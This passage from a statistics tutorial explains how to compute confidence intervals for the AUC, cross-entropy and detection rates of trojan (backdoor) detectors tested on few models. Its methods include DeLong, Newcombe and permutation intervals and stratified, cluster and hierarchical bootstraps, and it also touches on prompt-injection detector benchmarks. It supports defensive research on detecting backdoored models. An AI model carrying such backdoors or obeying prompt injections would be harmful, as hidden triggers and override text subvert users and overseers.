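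The margin of error depends heavily on the number of models tested. An AUC of 0.90 has a margin of ±0.19 with six models per class, as in TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, and ±0.05 with 72 per class. If Hossain and Oates's test sets were evenly split between clean and trojaned models, their margins should have been about ±0.09 for the digit networks and ±0.05 for the object detectors. In that case, one published margin was too narrow and the other too wide.

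DeLong's method, named after the statistician Elizabeth DeLong, makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. For each trojaned model, the analyst calculates the share of clean models that it outscores. In architecture C these shares are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. For each clean model, the analyst calculates the share of trojaned models that outscore it, and here these also happen to be 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. Both sets average 0.80, the AUC, and both have a variance of 0.06. The variance of the AUC is then

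0.06/5 + 0.06/5 = 0.024

which makes the standard error 0.155, close to the Hanley-McNeil figure. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) gives the corresponding quantities for the whole population of models, Var[*G*(*X*)] and Var[*F*(*Y*)]. *F*(*Y*) is the share of all possible clean models that a trojaned model with score *Y* outscores, and *G*(*X*) is the share of all possible trojaned models that score below a clean model with score *X*. DeLong's method estimates each variance from the models at hand, and five values give only a rough estimate of a variance.

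### Intervals for a high or perfect AUC

Architecture A has an AUC of 1.00, which makes every term in the Hanley-McNeil formula zero. DeLong's method also gives zero, because every model's share is 1 and so the shares don't vary. Both methods would produce 1.00 ± 0, which is the same mistake as applying the textbook formula to ten out of ten.

Standard intervals can be too narrow even when the AUC is below 1.00. Medical researchers face the same problem, since early studies of a diagnostic test often have few patients and high AUCs. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) compared ten intervals on simulated studies. With 40 subjects and a true AUC of 0.90, three of the standard intervals contained the true value in only 88% to 90% of studies. One of the three was the Mann-Whitney interval, the estimated AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors,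 which the statistics package SAS reports.

An interval based on the logit of the AUC, ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), did much better, with coverage of about 95% or 96%. The analyst calculates the interval on the logit scale and converts its limits back, so they always lie between 0 and 1. For architecture C, with DeLong's standard error, the interval is 0.37 to 0.96. However, the logit is infinite when the classes are perfectly separated, which gives an AUC of 1.00. This happened in only 14 of the 10,000 studies that Kottas and colleagues simulated with 40 subjects and a true AUC of 0.90. With five models per class and the same true AUC, Hanley and McNeil's exponential assumption implies that it would happen in 34% of tests.

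Kottas and colleagues propose an interval for readers who know only the AUC and the total number of subjects. With a correction of 1/(2*n*), it can be calculated at an AUC of 1.00, but for ten models it runs from 0.95 to 1.00. This is far too optimistic, and the smallest study in their simulations had 40 subjects.

A better choice for perfect results comes from Robert Newcombe, who evaluated several large-sample intervals for AUC. Newcombe (2005), in *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann–Whitney statistic*, covers these methods, and the one that usually carries his name applies Wilson's idea to the Hanley-McNeil variance. It keeps every true AUC for which the observed AUC lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at the true AUC under consideration. This requires solving an equation numerically, but a short program can do it:

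| Architecture | AUC | Standard error | AUC ± 1.96 standard errors | Newcombe interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.73 to 1.11 | 0.55 to 0.99 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.51 to 1.09 | 0.43 to 0.95 |
| D | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.93 | 0.24 to 0.83 |

The lower limit of 0.64 for architecture A is reasonable even though its result was perfect. Under the exponential assumption, a detector with a true AUC of 0.64 would perfectly separate five trojaned models from five clean ones in about 2% of tests, close to the 2.5% that a 95% interval allows on each side. A detector with a true AUC of 0.80 would do so in 12% of tests. The four intervals overlap heavily, so the spread from 0.56 to 1.00 is weaker evidence of real differences between the architectures than it appears.

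### The permutation check

A detector whose scores have nothing to do with trojans would still get an AUC of 1.00 by luck in 0.4% of tests. With such a detector, any five of the ten models are equally likely to be the trojaned ones. There are 252 ways to choose five models from ten, and only one of those sets is the five highest-scoring models, so the chance of a perfect result is 1 in 252.

The same counting works for other results. Of the 252 arrangements, 4 (1.6%) give an AUC of at least 0.92, 19 (7.5%) give at least 0.80, and 106 (42%) give at least 0.56. By the common 5% standard, the results for A and B rule out a useless detector, but those for C and D do not. This check needs no standard error or assumption about the shape of the distributions, so it remains valid in the smallest tests, though it may not prove much in them. With three trojaned and three clean models, as there may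 have been among the LoRA models in the April 2024 round, a useless detector would separate the two groups perfectly by luck in 1 of 20 tests on average.

Statisticians call this the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test when they apply it to ranks. According to *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter*, an interval paired with the test should ideally exclude 0.5 exactly when the test rejects the hypothesis that the detector is useless. The Newcombe intervals in the example meet this standard, but the textbook interval for architecture C does not. It starts at 0.51, which appears to rule out a useless detector, although a useless detector would do at least as well as the observed result by luck in 7.5% of tests.

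The test can't supply a margin of error by itself. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022) explains that the test's usual variance formula is correct only if clean and trojaned models have the same distribution of scores. For five models per class, that formula gives a standard error of 0.19 at every AUC, about twice the Hanley-McNeil figure for architecture B. A detector's scores can also contain a clear signal when its AUC is 0.5, for example if some trojaned models score unusually high and others unusually low, while clean models score in the middle.

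The same paper discusses a small-sample correction that Edgar Brunner and Ullrich Munzel proposed in 2000. It replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution to allow for uncertainty in the standard error. For architecture C, the multiplier is 2.31, which widens the margin with DeLong's standard error from ±0.30 to ±0.36. The correction improves coverage, but the upper limit is still above 1, and the margin for a perfect result is still zero because the estimated standard error is zero.

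### Cross-entropy

TrojAI's leaderboard showed a 95% confidence interval beside each detector's cross-entropy. NIST's documentation lists this column as "CE 95% CI" but gives no formula. Cross-entropy is an average of one loss per model, so the usual interval would be that average plus or minus 1.96 *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the losses and *n* is the number of models.

Suppose a detector is tested on 12 models, the number in the April 2024 round. For eleven of them, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90, for a cross-entropy loss of −ln 0.90 = 0.105 each. For the twelfth, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.605. The average loss is 0.48 and the standard error is 0.375, so the usual interval runs from −0.25 to 1.22. The lower limit is impossible because cross-entropy can't be negative.

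The upper limit is also unreliable. Nearly all the uncertainty is about how often the detector makes a confident error, and the test contains only one. For one error in 12, the Wilson interval is 1.5% to 35%. If every loss is either 0.105 or 4.605, those error rates correspond to cross-entropies of 0.17 and 1.70. The average is much closer to 0.17 than to 1.70, and a symmetric interval can't reflect that. Real losses take many values, so this conversion only illustrates how lopsided the uncertainty is.

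A test is even more misleading when it happens to contain no confident errors. If the true rate of confident errors is one in 12, this happens in 35% of tests of 12 models. Every loss is then 0.105, and the usual interval is 0.105 ± 0, although the detector's true cross-entropy is 0.48.

The margin also depends on how a team adjusts its probabilities. If the team in the example kept every output between 0.05 and 0.95, the loss on the confident error would fall from 4.605 to 3.00. The average loss would fall to 0.35 and its margin would shrink from ±0.73 to ±0.47, although the detector would rank the models no better.

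The leaderboard's main table showed only each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy. The best of many submissions tends to be one that was lucky on those test models, and an interval calculated for a single submission does not allow for that. NIST warned readers that the scores and their intervals described performance only on the specific dataset, not the general quality of a detector.

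### Miller and Bowyer on the central limit theorem

Researchers who evaluate language models disagree about how much of this matters in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook formula. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population, much as a TrojAI test set is a draw from NIST's generating distribution. He argues that the central limit theorem covers any evaluation with many questions and scores of finite variance, so the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data, is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the metric is complicated.

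Bowyer and colleagues argue that many evaluations are too small for the textbook 95% interval. They simulated 80,000 data sets from tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson intervals did well at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For ten correct answers out of ten, the Bayesian interval is 72% to 99.8%, nearly the same as Wilson's.

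The Bayesian interval had an advantage in the main simulation because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. When they repeated the experiment with other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally still at least as good as the textbook interval's. The Wilson interval assumes no such distribution, so its good results are stronger evidence against the textbook interval.

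The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook formula works when its assumptions hold. They argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that safer intervals are just as easy to calculate. Miller limits his advice to large evaluations and, based on his calculations, suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new one.

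The two do disagree about medium-sized evaluations. One of Miller's examples, a coding test called HumanEval, has 164 questions, fewer than the "few hundred" that Bowyer and colleagues ask for. But for 137 correct answers out of 164, the textbook interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%, so the choice of interval makes little difference. It makes a large difference with ten models, which is not a large number under any reading of Miller's advice.

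The recommendations of Bowyer and colleagues are enough for detection rates and false-positive rates, but they cover only yes-or-no results and measures built from counts of them. Cross-entropy is a plain average, so Miller's recommendation to use the textbook formula applies to it, but a few confident errors can dominate that average even in a much larger test. If 1% of a detector's answers are confident errors like the one above, a test of 100 models has a 37% chance of containing none.

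## When does the bootstrap work with few models?

The formulas for the standard error of an AUC rest on assumptions about the scores, and many other metrics have no convenient formula at all. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron invented, replaces the formula with computation and works the same way for almost any metric. The analyst treats the models already tested as if they were the whole population and draws imaginary new tests from them. For architecture C, with its five clean and five trojaned models, the procedure is:

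1. Pick one of the five clean models at random, put it back, and repeat until there are five picks. Some models will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the five trojaned models.
3. Calculate the AUC of the ten picks.
4. Repeat the first three steps, typically 10,000 times.

One redraw might contain clean scores of 0.10, 0.35, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70 and trojaned scores of 0.30, 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90. The trojaned model that scored 0.30 appears twice, and the AUC is 16/25, or 0.64. That model is missing from 33% of redraws and appears at least twice in 26%, so the redrawn AUCs vary a good deal. Their standard deviation is the bootstrap standard error.

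### What to redraw

The usual rule is to redraw the data the way the researchers collected them, but to keep fixed whatever the test held fixed. For comparisons of two groups, Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, therefore keeps each group at its original size. A tester who trained five clean and five trojaned models should likewise redraw five of each. If the tester instead drew ten models from the combined pool, 11% of redraws would contain two or fewer models of one class. Those redraws would add variation that the real test could not have had, and a few would have no AUC because one class was missing.

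The bootstrap should redraw whole models, each with all its prompts. In the earlier example of four models with 100 prompts each, the correct standard error was 0.077. Redrawing the 400 prompts individually gives about 0.020, the same wrong answer as the textbook formula. Redrawing whole models gives about 0.067, which is still somewhat too small but much closer.

Medical tests with repeated measurements raise the same problem. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC* simulated such data and tried a bootstrap that ignored which measurements came from the same subject. In four settings where subjects differed a lot, this bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true AUC only 63% to 82% of the time.

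### Four ways to get an interval

Five models allow only 126 distinct redraws of each class, if order doesn't matter, so architecture C has 126 × 126 = 15,876 possible redraws. That is few enough to work out the exact probability of every AUC. The bootstrap standard error is 0.148, and the usual methods then give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Interval for architecture C |
|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.44 to 1.00 |
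| Basic | 0.60 to 1.16 |
| BCa | 0.36 to 1.00 |
| Bootstrap-t | No lower limit |
| Newcombe, for comparison | 0.43 to 0.95 |

The **percentile** interval spans the middle 95% of the redrawn AUCs. It can't go above 1, and it extends further below the estimate than above it because the redrawn AUCs do. For an average of skewed data, however, Hesterberg calculates that the interval is only about a third as asymmetric as it should be.

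The **basic** interval assumes that the observed AUC differs from the true one in the same way that redrawn AUCs differ from the observed one. The redraws reach 0.36 below the observed 0.80 and 0.20 above it, so the interval runs from 0.20 below the observed AUC to 0.36 above it, or 0.60 to 1.16. This method corrects for an estimate that tends to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. But it also reverses the asymmetry of the redraws, which here makes the lower limit far too high and the upper limit impossible, since an AUC cannot exceed 1. Hesterberg advises against using it in practice.

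The **BCa** interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) is a percentile interval with adjusted cut-offs. One adjustment depends on how many redraws fall below the observed value, and the other on how the standard error changes as the true value changes. For architecture C, the lower cut-off moves from 2.5% to 0.7% when redraws that tie with the observed AUC are counted as half below it. With so few models, the treatment of ties affects the interval. If they aren't counted at all, the lower limit drops from 0.36 to 0.32.

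The **bootstrap-t** interval divides each redraw's error by that redraw's own standard error. Quantiles of these ratios replace the usual multiplier of 1.96, which corrects for skewness and for the unreliability of a standard error estimated from few models. For averages, it was the most accurate of the intervals Hesterberg simulated. He counted a 95% interval as accurate if it missed on each side between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time. With data from an exponential distribution, the bootstrap-t needed about 100 observations to meet this standard, the percentile interval about 2,400 and the ordinary t interval about 4,800.

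The bootstrap-t interval fails on architecture C because 12% of the redraws separate the classes perfectly. DeLong's standard error is zero for these redraws, and the method divides by it. The largest 2.5% of the ratios, which determine the lower limit, are therefore infinite.

Another simulation study, *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, ranked the intervals differently. It examined measures of how much extra information improves a medical prediction, including the change in AUC, and counted coverage between 94% and 96% as acceptable. Bootstrap-t intervals met that standard in 18% of the logistic-regression scenarios, percentile intervals in 23% and bias-corrected intervals in 36%. Percentile intervals mostly contained the true value too often, and bootstrap-t intervals mostly not often enough. An interval that works well for an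 average may therefore work badly for a measure based on ranks, such as AUC.

### Why the intervals are too narrow

The scores in a small test vary less around their own average than around the true one, because their average is calculated from those same scores. The standard variance formula corrects for this by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, where *n* is the number of models. The bootstrap treats the *n* models as the entire population, so it omits this correction. Its standard error for an average is too small by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*), which is 0.89 for five models. The shortfall is smaller for architecture C's AUC, where the bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.148 and DeLong's method gives 0.155.

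The percentile interval has a second fault, which is that it lacks the larger multiplier that a t-distribution would supply for a small sample. Hesterberg tabulates the combined effect of the two faults on an average of normally distributed data:

| Observations | Shrinkage of the standard error | Approximate coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 93% |
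| 40 | 0.99 | 94% |

The factor depends on the size of each group that the analyst redraws separately, not on the total number of models. A test of 40 models still has the factor 0.89 if the analyst redraws them in groups of five. Hesterberg describes a British government department that wanted to bootstrap a survey with two people in each group, where the factor is 0.71. He says the bootstrap is better suited to large samples and classical formulas to small ones, the opposite of what people tend to think.

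Using more bootstrap redraws does not make up for having few models. It removes only the random error from using 10,000 redraws instead of every possible one. The intervals for architecture C are already computed from every possible redraw, so they match what an analyst would get from infinitely many, and all of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only ten models.

Coverage can also be poor with somewhat larger samples. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a study of models that predict where species live, tested percentile intervals for a reweighted version of AUC. With 30 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the scenario. In two of the four scenarios, coverage was only about 70% even with 10,000 observations, which suggests the reweighted estimate was biased. Ordinary AUC doesn't have this bias, so its intervals should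 improve as the sample grows.

### Perfect and nearly perfect results

Architecture A has an AUC of 1.00. Its two classes are perfectly separated, so all 15,876 redraws of the models also give 1.00, and the interval is 1.00 to 1.00.

This is common in small tests of good detectors. Under Hanley and McNeil's exponential assumption, the share of tests with perfect separation is:

| Models per class | True AUC 0.90 | True AUC 0.98 |
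|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 80% |
| 10 | 7% | 57% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 26% |

In each of these tests, the bootstrap interval has zero width and misses the true AUC. With five models per class and a true AUC of 0.98, a nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value at most 20% of the time. Better detectors require more models before the bootstrap is useful.

The bootstrap has a similar problem with cross-entropy when confident errors are rare. In the earlier example of 12 models, one had a loss of 4.605 and the others had 0.105 each. The percentile interval is 0.105 to 1.23. Its lower limit is possible, unlike the textbook interval's −0.25, but its upper limit is almost the same as the textbook's 1.22. The redraws can only repeat the one confident error in the test. They omit it 35% of the time, which gives them a standard error of zero, so the bootstrap-t fails here too.

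In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied a related task, detecting prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. They trained each of two neural detectors five times with different seeds and resampled the test examples 10,000 times to calculate confidence intervals for their main results. They left out the intervals for AUC because both detectors scored above 0.997 and they considered the bootstrap unreliable so close to 1. Instead, they pointed readers to the variation between seeds.

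Leaving out a misleading interval is sensible, but variation between seeds measures only how much the AUC changes when the researchers retrain the detector and test it on the same examples. For the better detector, with an AUC of 0.9983, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.0004. The test set had 2,070 injections and 1,848 harmless prompts, for which the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.0006. Both are tiny, and with thousands of examples the researchers could have computed a logit interval of the kind that Kottas and colleagues tested.

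The distinction between test examples and training runs mattered more elsewhere in the study. Shire and Kim added deliberately difficult harmless prompts to the training data, and one detector's false-positive rate on prompts from public sources fell from 46% to 39%. Resampling the test examples gave a 95% interval of −8.4 to −5.8 percentage points for the change in that rate, which seems conclusive. But the drop varied so much between the five training runs that a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.13. Shire and Kim treated the training run as the right unit because they had added the prompts once per run, and they called the improvement suggestive rather than established.

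### Metrics that depend on one or two models

Some metrics are hard to bootstrap even when the result is far from perfect. A common one is the true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate, the share of trojaned models the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of clean ones.

In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used this metric for a related task, detecting whether a language model's reinforcement-learning data had included a particular maths problem. Their test used 30 problems that had been in the data and 30 that had not. They resampled each group separately 10,000 times and reset the threshold each time. At one checkpoint, a rival method, Self-Critique, had an AUC of 0.70 (interval 0.55 to 0.85). At the same checkpoint, Self-Critique combined with their own method had a true-positive rate of 0.23 (interval 0.00 to 0.92).

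With 30 negative examples, a 5% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm, so the threshold lies near the second-highest negative score. The highest-scoring negative appears at least twice in 26% of bootstrap resamples, which raises the threshold to its score. The top two negatives are both missing from 13% of resamples, which can lower the threshold a lot. Nearly all the variation in the true-positive rate then comes from one or two examples.

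Gwak and colleagues warn readers not to interpret small differences in this metric, but they calculated intervals for only one of their three language models. In their introduction, they claim a true-positive rate up to 3.5 times that of the best earlier method. This matches rates of 0.46 and 0.13 on one of the other two models, for which they give no intervals. With 30 positive examples, every rate should be a multiple of 1/30, but the reported rates of 0.231 and 0.192 are not. They match 6/26 and 5/26, so the method may have produced scores for only 26 of the 30 examples.

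Tests of trojan detectors often have few clean models. With fewer than 20, a single false alarm puts the false-positive rate above 5%, so a threshold that keeps the rate within 5% must lie above the highest clean score. Hesterberg points out that the bootstrap fails altogether for the maximum of a sample, since no resample can contain a value higher than the highest one observed.

### Remedies and what they cost

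The simplest way to correct the standard error is to draw *n* − 1 models from each class instead of *n*. This correction is exact for an average. For architecture C's AUC, it gives a standard error of 0.167, which is slightly too large. Hesterberg also describes an expanded percentile interval, which moves the cut-offs outwards to allow for both causes of narrowness. With five observations, it uses the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. Coverage improves greatly but is still poor with so few observations. Neither method helps with a perfect result, because every redraw still gives 1.00.

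A smoothed bootstrap adds a small random amount to every redrawn score. Scores that lie close together can then change order, so even a perfect result may get an interval with some width. However, the interval then depends on the spacing of the scores. For example, taking the logarithm of every score would leave the AUC unchanged but alter the smoothed interval. The added noise also tends to lower the redrawn AUCs, because it blurs any separation the detector achieved.

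In a parametric bootstrap, the analyst fits a distribution to each class's scores and draws new scores from it. Normal distributions fit architecture C fairly well and imply an AUC of 0.79, close to the observed 0.80. Hesterberg suggests that making such extra assumptions may be preferable to using the ordinary bootstrap in the smallest samples.

Bootstraps that draw from fitted distributions can also create false confidence. Suppose a detector gives five clean models scores of about 0.2 and five trojaned models scores of about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each class. The fitted normal distributions barely overlap, so almost every redraw gives an AUC of 1.00. Now suppose that one trojan in ten evades the detector and scores like a clean model. The true AUC would be about 0.95, but 59% of tests with five trojaned models would include no such trojan. In those tests, a distribution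 fitted to the trojaned models' scores couldn't reveal this kind of failure.

Exact and score-based methods compute intervals without resampling. Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals work for error rates, and the Newcombe interval works for AUC, giving a lower limit of 0.64 for architecture A. But each method covers only one kind of metric, and Newcombe's relies on the exponential assumption.

### Choosing a method

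For detection rates and false-positive rates, a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval is preferable to the bootstrap at any sample size. The bootstrap offers no advantage for these rates, and it gives a perfect rate an interval of zero width.

For AUC, the choice of interval depends on the number of models and the share of bootstrap redraws that equal exactly 1.00. If that share exceeds 2.5%, the percentile interval's upper limit is 1.00 and the bootstrap-t has no lower limit, so the Newcombe interval is the better choice. With five models per class, Newcombe is the better choice whatever the share. With about 20 or more per class and few redraws at 1.00, a percentile or BCa interval is reasonable, and the expanded percentile interval is safer.

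For cross-entropy, the bootstrap-t is a good choice if the test contains many different losses and no single model dominates the average. If one or two confident errors account for most of the average, it is better to report the number of such errors and a Wilson interval on their rate. For the true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate, it is better not to report a bootstrap interval with fewer than 20 clean models. Even with 30 negatives, Gwak and colleagues got an interval that covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

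## How should results from several architectures be resampled?

In the four-architecture example, a detector has a mean AUC of 0.82 on 40 models. An analyst can redraw the models within each architecture, as with a single architecture. But the four architectures are also a small selection from many possible network designs, and the margin of error depends on whether the analyst redraws the architectures too.

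### Fixed or random architectures

Statisticians call the architectures fixed if the claim concerns only the ones tested, so a repeat of the test would train new models of the same four architectures, A to D. They call the architectures random if the claim concerns a wider population that the tested ones represent, so a repeat would start by choosing new architectures.

Treating the architectures as fixed makes sense for a company that accepts models of only those four designs. It also avoids assuming that the four are a random sample of architectures, which they rarely are. Testers choose popular designs, or ones that their detector can handle, so it is unclear what population the four represent.

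However, most readers want to know whether a detector works on more than the designs in the paper. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark raised a similar problem in language research, where researchers tested a sample of words, analysed the results as if no other words mattered, and then drew conclusions about the whole language. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) likewise distinguish one trained model, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds. The original BERT scored higher than all 25 new versions on one task and lower than all of them on another, although small differences in training may explain part of this.

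A trojan detector's performance can depend heavily on model architecture, as the gap between ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2 models in TrojAI's September 2022 round showed. A paper that claims its detector works in general should therefore treat architectures as random. There is good reason to distrust any interval for untested architectures, because the tested ones were not randomly sampled, but an interval that covers only the tested ones does not show whether the detector works in general.

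The choice changes the result considerably in the four-architecture example. If the architectures are fixed, the only uncertainty comes from the models within each one. The Hanley-McNeil variances are 0, 0.0095, 0.0220 and 0.0361, so the standard error of the mean is

√(0 + 0.0095 + 0.0220 + 0.0361)/4 = 0.065

and the 95% interval is 0.69 to 0.95. The zero for architecture A is too optimistic, as it is for any perfect result, but it does little harm here. If A's true AUC were 0.95, the standard error would be 0.068.

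If the architectures are random, the analyst treats the four AUCs as four observations. Their standard deviation is 0.192, so the standard error is 0.192/√4 = 0.096. With four observations, the multiplier is 3.18, from the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. The interval runs from 0.51 to 1.13, or to 1.00 after truncation. The same 40 models are therefore enough to show that the detector works well on average on these four architectures, but not to tell whether it is much better than chance on average across architectures like them.

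### Averaging AUCs or pooling scores

The value 0.82 is the mean of four separate AUCs. Some papers instead pool all the scores and calculate one AUC, which can be lower or higher than that mean.

Suppose a detector gives clean models of one architecture scores of 0.1 to 0.2 and trojaned ones 0.3 to 0.4, and its scores for a second architecture are all 0.4 higher. The AUC is 1.00 within each architecture. But every trojaned model of the first architecture scores below every clean model of the second, so the pooled AUC is 0.75 if the four groups are the same size.

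Pooling can also make a useless detector look good if the share of trojaned models differs between architectures. Suppose that nine of ten models are trojaned in one architecture and one of ten in the other, and that the detector's score depends only on the architecture and is higher for the first. Its AUC is 0.50 within each architecture, because all the scores are tied, but 0.90 when the models are pooled.

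*Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* (2023) shows how large the difference can be in ordinary data. It simulates medical measurements, such as those of a person's two eyes, with people grouped in families. Disease always raises the score by the same amount, but baseline scores vary between families and between people. The AUC is 0.773 for two measurements from the same person, 0.682 for two members of the same family and 0.631 for people from different families.

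The pooled AUC is more relevant if users will apply one threshold to every architecture, because differences in the general level of the scores between architectures will then cause errors, which the pooled AUC reflects. The average of the separate AUCs is more relevant if users can set a threshold for each architecture.

The pooled AUC is also harder to bootstrap when the analyst redraws architectures. With four architectures that have equal numbers of models, a quarter of the pairs in the original data compare two models of the same architecture. A redraw often contains two copies of one architecture, and pairs across those copies also share an architecture, so the average share of same-architecture pairs rises to 7/16. If the AUC is 0.82 within architectures and 0.70 across them, the pooled AUC is 0.73 but the redraws average about 0.75. The average of separate AUCs doesn't have this problem.

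### Three ways to redraw

The stratified bootstrap treats architectures as fixed:

1. Keep all four architectures.
2. Within each one, redraw five clean and five trojaned models with replacement.
3. Calculate the four AUCs and average them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The cluster bootstrap treats them as random and redraws only whole architectures:

1. Draw four architectures with replacement from A to D.
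2. Keep all ten models of each architecture drawn, and count an architecture twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Average the four AUCs.
4. Repeat.

The hierarchical bootstrap draws four architectures with replacement and then redraws the clean and trojaned models within each one. If it draws architecture C twice, it redraws the models separately for each copy.

Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, recommend resampling in a way that matches physically repeating the experiment many times as closely as possible. By this rule, if a tester has 50 models of one architecture and five of another but would weight the two architectures equally in any repeat, the resampling should weight them equally too.

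| Method | Architectures | Standard error of the mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified bootstrap | Fixed | About 0.065 |
| Cluster bootstrap | Random | 0.083 |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | Random | About 0.105 |
| Standard deviation of the four AUCs, divided by √4 | Random | 0.096 |

The cluster bootstrap underestimates the standard error, as any bootstrap of a small sample does. With four architectures, this shrinks the standard error by a factor of √(3/4), or about 0.87.

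The hierarchical bootstrap has this fault too, but it also counts some of the noise twice. The observed AUCs differ partly because the detector really does work better on some architectures and partly because each AUC rests on only ten models. Their variance of 0.0368 contains both parts, so redrawing whole architectures already allows for both. Redrawing the models as well adds the second part again, which averages 0.0169. The hierarchical variance of the mean is therefore

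(¾ × 0.0368 + 0.0169)/4 = 0.0111

and the standard error is 0.105. The two errors happen to offset each other. With four architectures they would cancel exactly if noise within architectures made up a quarter of the observed variance. Here it makes up nearly half, so the result is somewhat too large. With many architectures, the first error disappears and only the double counting remains.

Anthony Davison and David Hinkley considered both versions in their 1997 textbook on the bootstrap and preferred to redraw only the groups, because this reproduces the variation in the original data more closely.

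### How the methods perform in simulations

Ignoring the grouping altogether can greatly inflate the false positive rate. Saravanan and colleagues cite a survey of 314 neuroscience papers in which about 53% had nested data, such as many neurons from each of a few animals. In their simulations, standard tests that treated every neuron as independent gave false positives more than 45% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

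They measure the problem with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. With *n* observations per group, the variance of an overall average is larger than it would be for independent data by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

In the earlier example of four models with 100 prompts each, ρ was 0.14, so the design effect was 14.9 and the 400 prompts were equivalent to only 27 independent ones. The same formula applies to models within architectures. If ρ is 0.2 for a detector's right and wrong answers and each architecture has ten models, the design effect is 2.8, and 40 models are equivalent to about 14 independent ones.

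The best evidence on AUC comes from veterinary research. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, simulated an antibody test on 100 pigs with six measurements each. They created 2,000 data sets for each setting and calculated nominal 95% intervals with each bootstrap. The table gives the coverage in three settings with a true AUC of 0.91:

| Share of variance between pigs | Ignoring pigs | Cluster | Hierarchical |
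|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| 45% | 82% | 94% | 96% |
| 98% | 63% | 94% | 95% |

In these settings, 60 of the 100 pigs contributed both healthy and infected measurements. When each pig contributed only one kind, coverage of the bootstrap that ignored which pig each measurement came from fell further, to between 55% and 75% in the settings where pigs differed a lot.

The hierarchical intervals contained the true value too often when pigs hardly differed, as expected from counting the noise twice. With six measurements per pig, the double counting should then widen an interval by a factor of about √(1 + 5/6), or 1.35. The simulated hierarchical intervals were 1.34 to 1.35 times as wide as the cluster intervals. Pang and colleagues suggest that the cluster bootstrap may be preferable because it is simpler and gives narrower intervals with adequate coverage.

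The family simulation in *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* used fewer groups. With 20 families of two people, percentile bootstrap intervals had 93.5% coverage. DeLong's method, which ignores families, did about as well, averaging 93.8% over the settings in that part of the study. It probably did well because disease occurred at random within families, so healthy and diseased members alike tended to score higher in high-scoring families. Testers get a similar benefit when they include equal numbers of clean and trojaned models in every architecture.

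Neither simulation fully represents a test of a trojan detector. In both, the condition raised the score by the same amount in every group, and the groups differed only in their general score level. In the four-architecture example, the more serious problem is that the detector separates the classes perfectly in A and barely at all in D. A pooled AUC would mix differences in level with differences in separation, and good coverage when only the level varies does not guarantee good coverage when the separation varies too.

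When data have more than two levels, an analyst must also choose which level to redraw. Wang, Reiser and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Bootstrap Methods for Mixed Model Analysis of Longitudinal Data*, simulated 92 classrooms of five students, each tested six times. Redrawing whole classrooms gave percentile intervals with 93% to 96% coverage for the average grades and the effects of treatment and time. Redrawing students without regard to classroom reduced coverage to 86% for the average level and the treatment effect. Coverage was 7% for the amount by which classrooms differed. An analyst who redraws models without regard to architecture makes the same mistake.

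Each classroom in that study had a single treatment, so Wang and colleagues redrew the classrooms separately in each treatment group. Similarly, if a tester deliberately chose three convolutional networks and three transformers, every redraw should contain three of each. This matches how the architectures were chosen, but it leaves only three in each group to redraw from.

### When there are only a few architectures

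Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Christopher Field and Alan Welsh that the cluster bootstrap's variance becomes correct as the number of groups grows. The groups here are architectures, so training more models of the same few architectures doesn't help.

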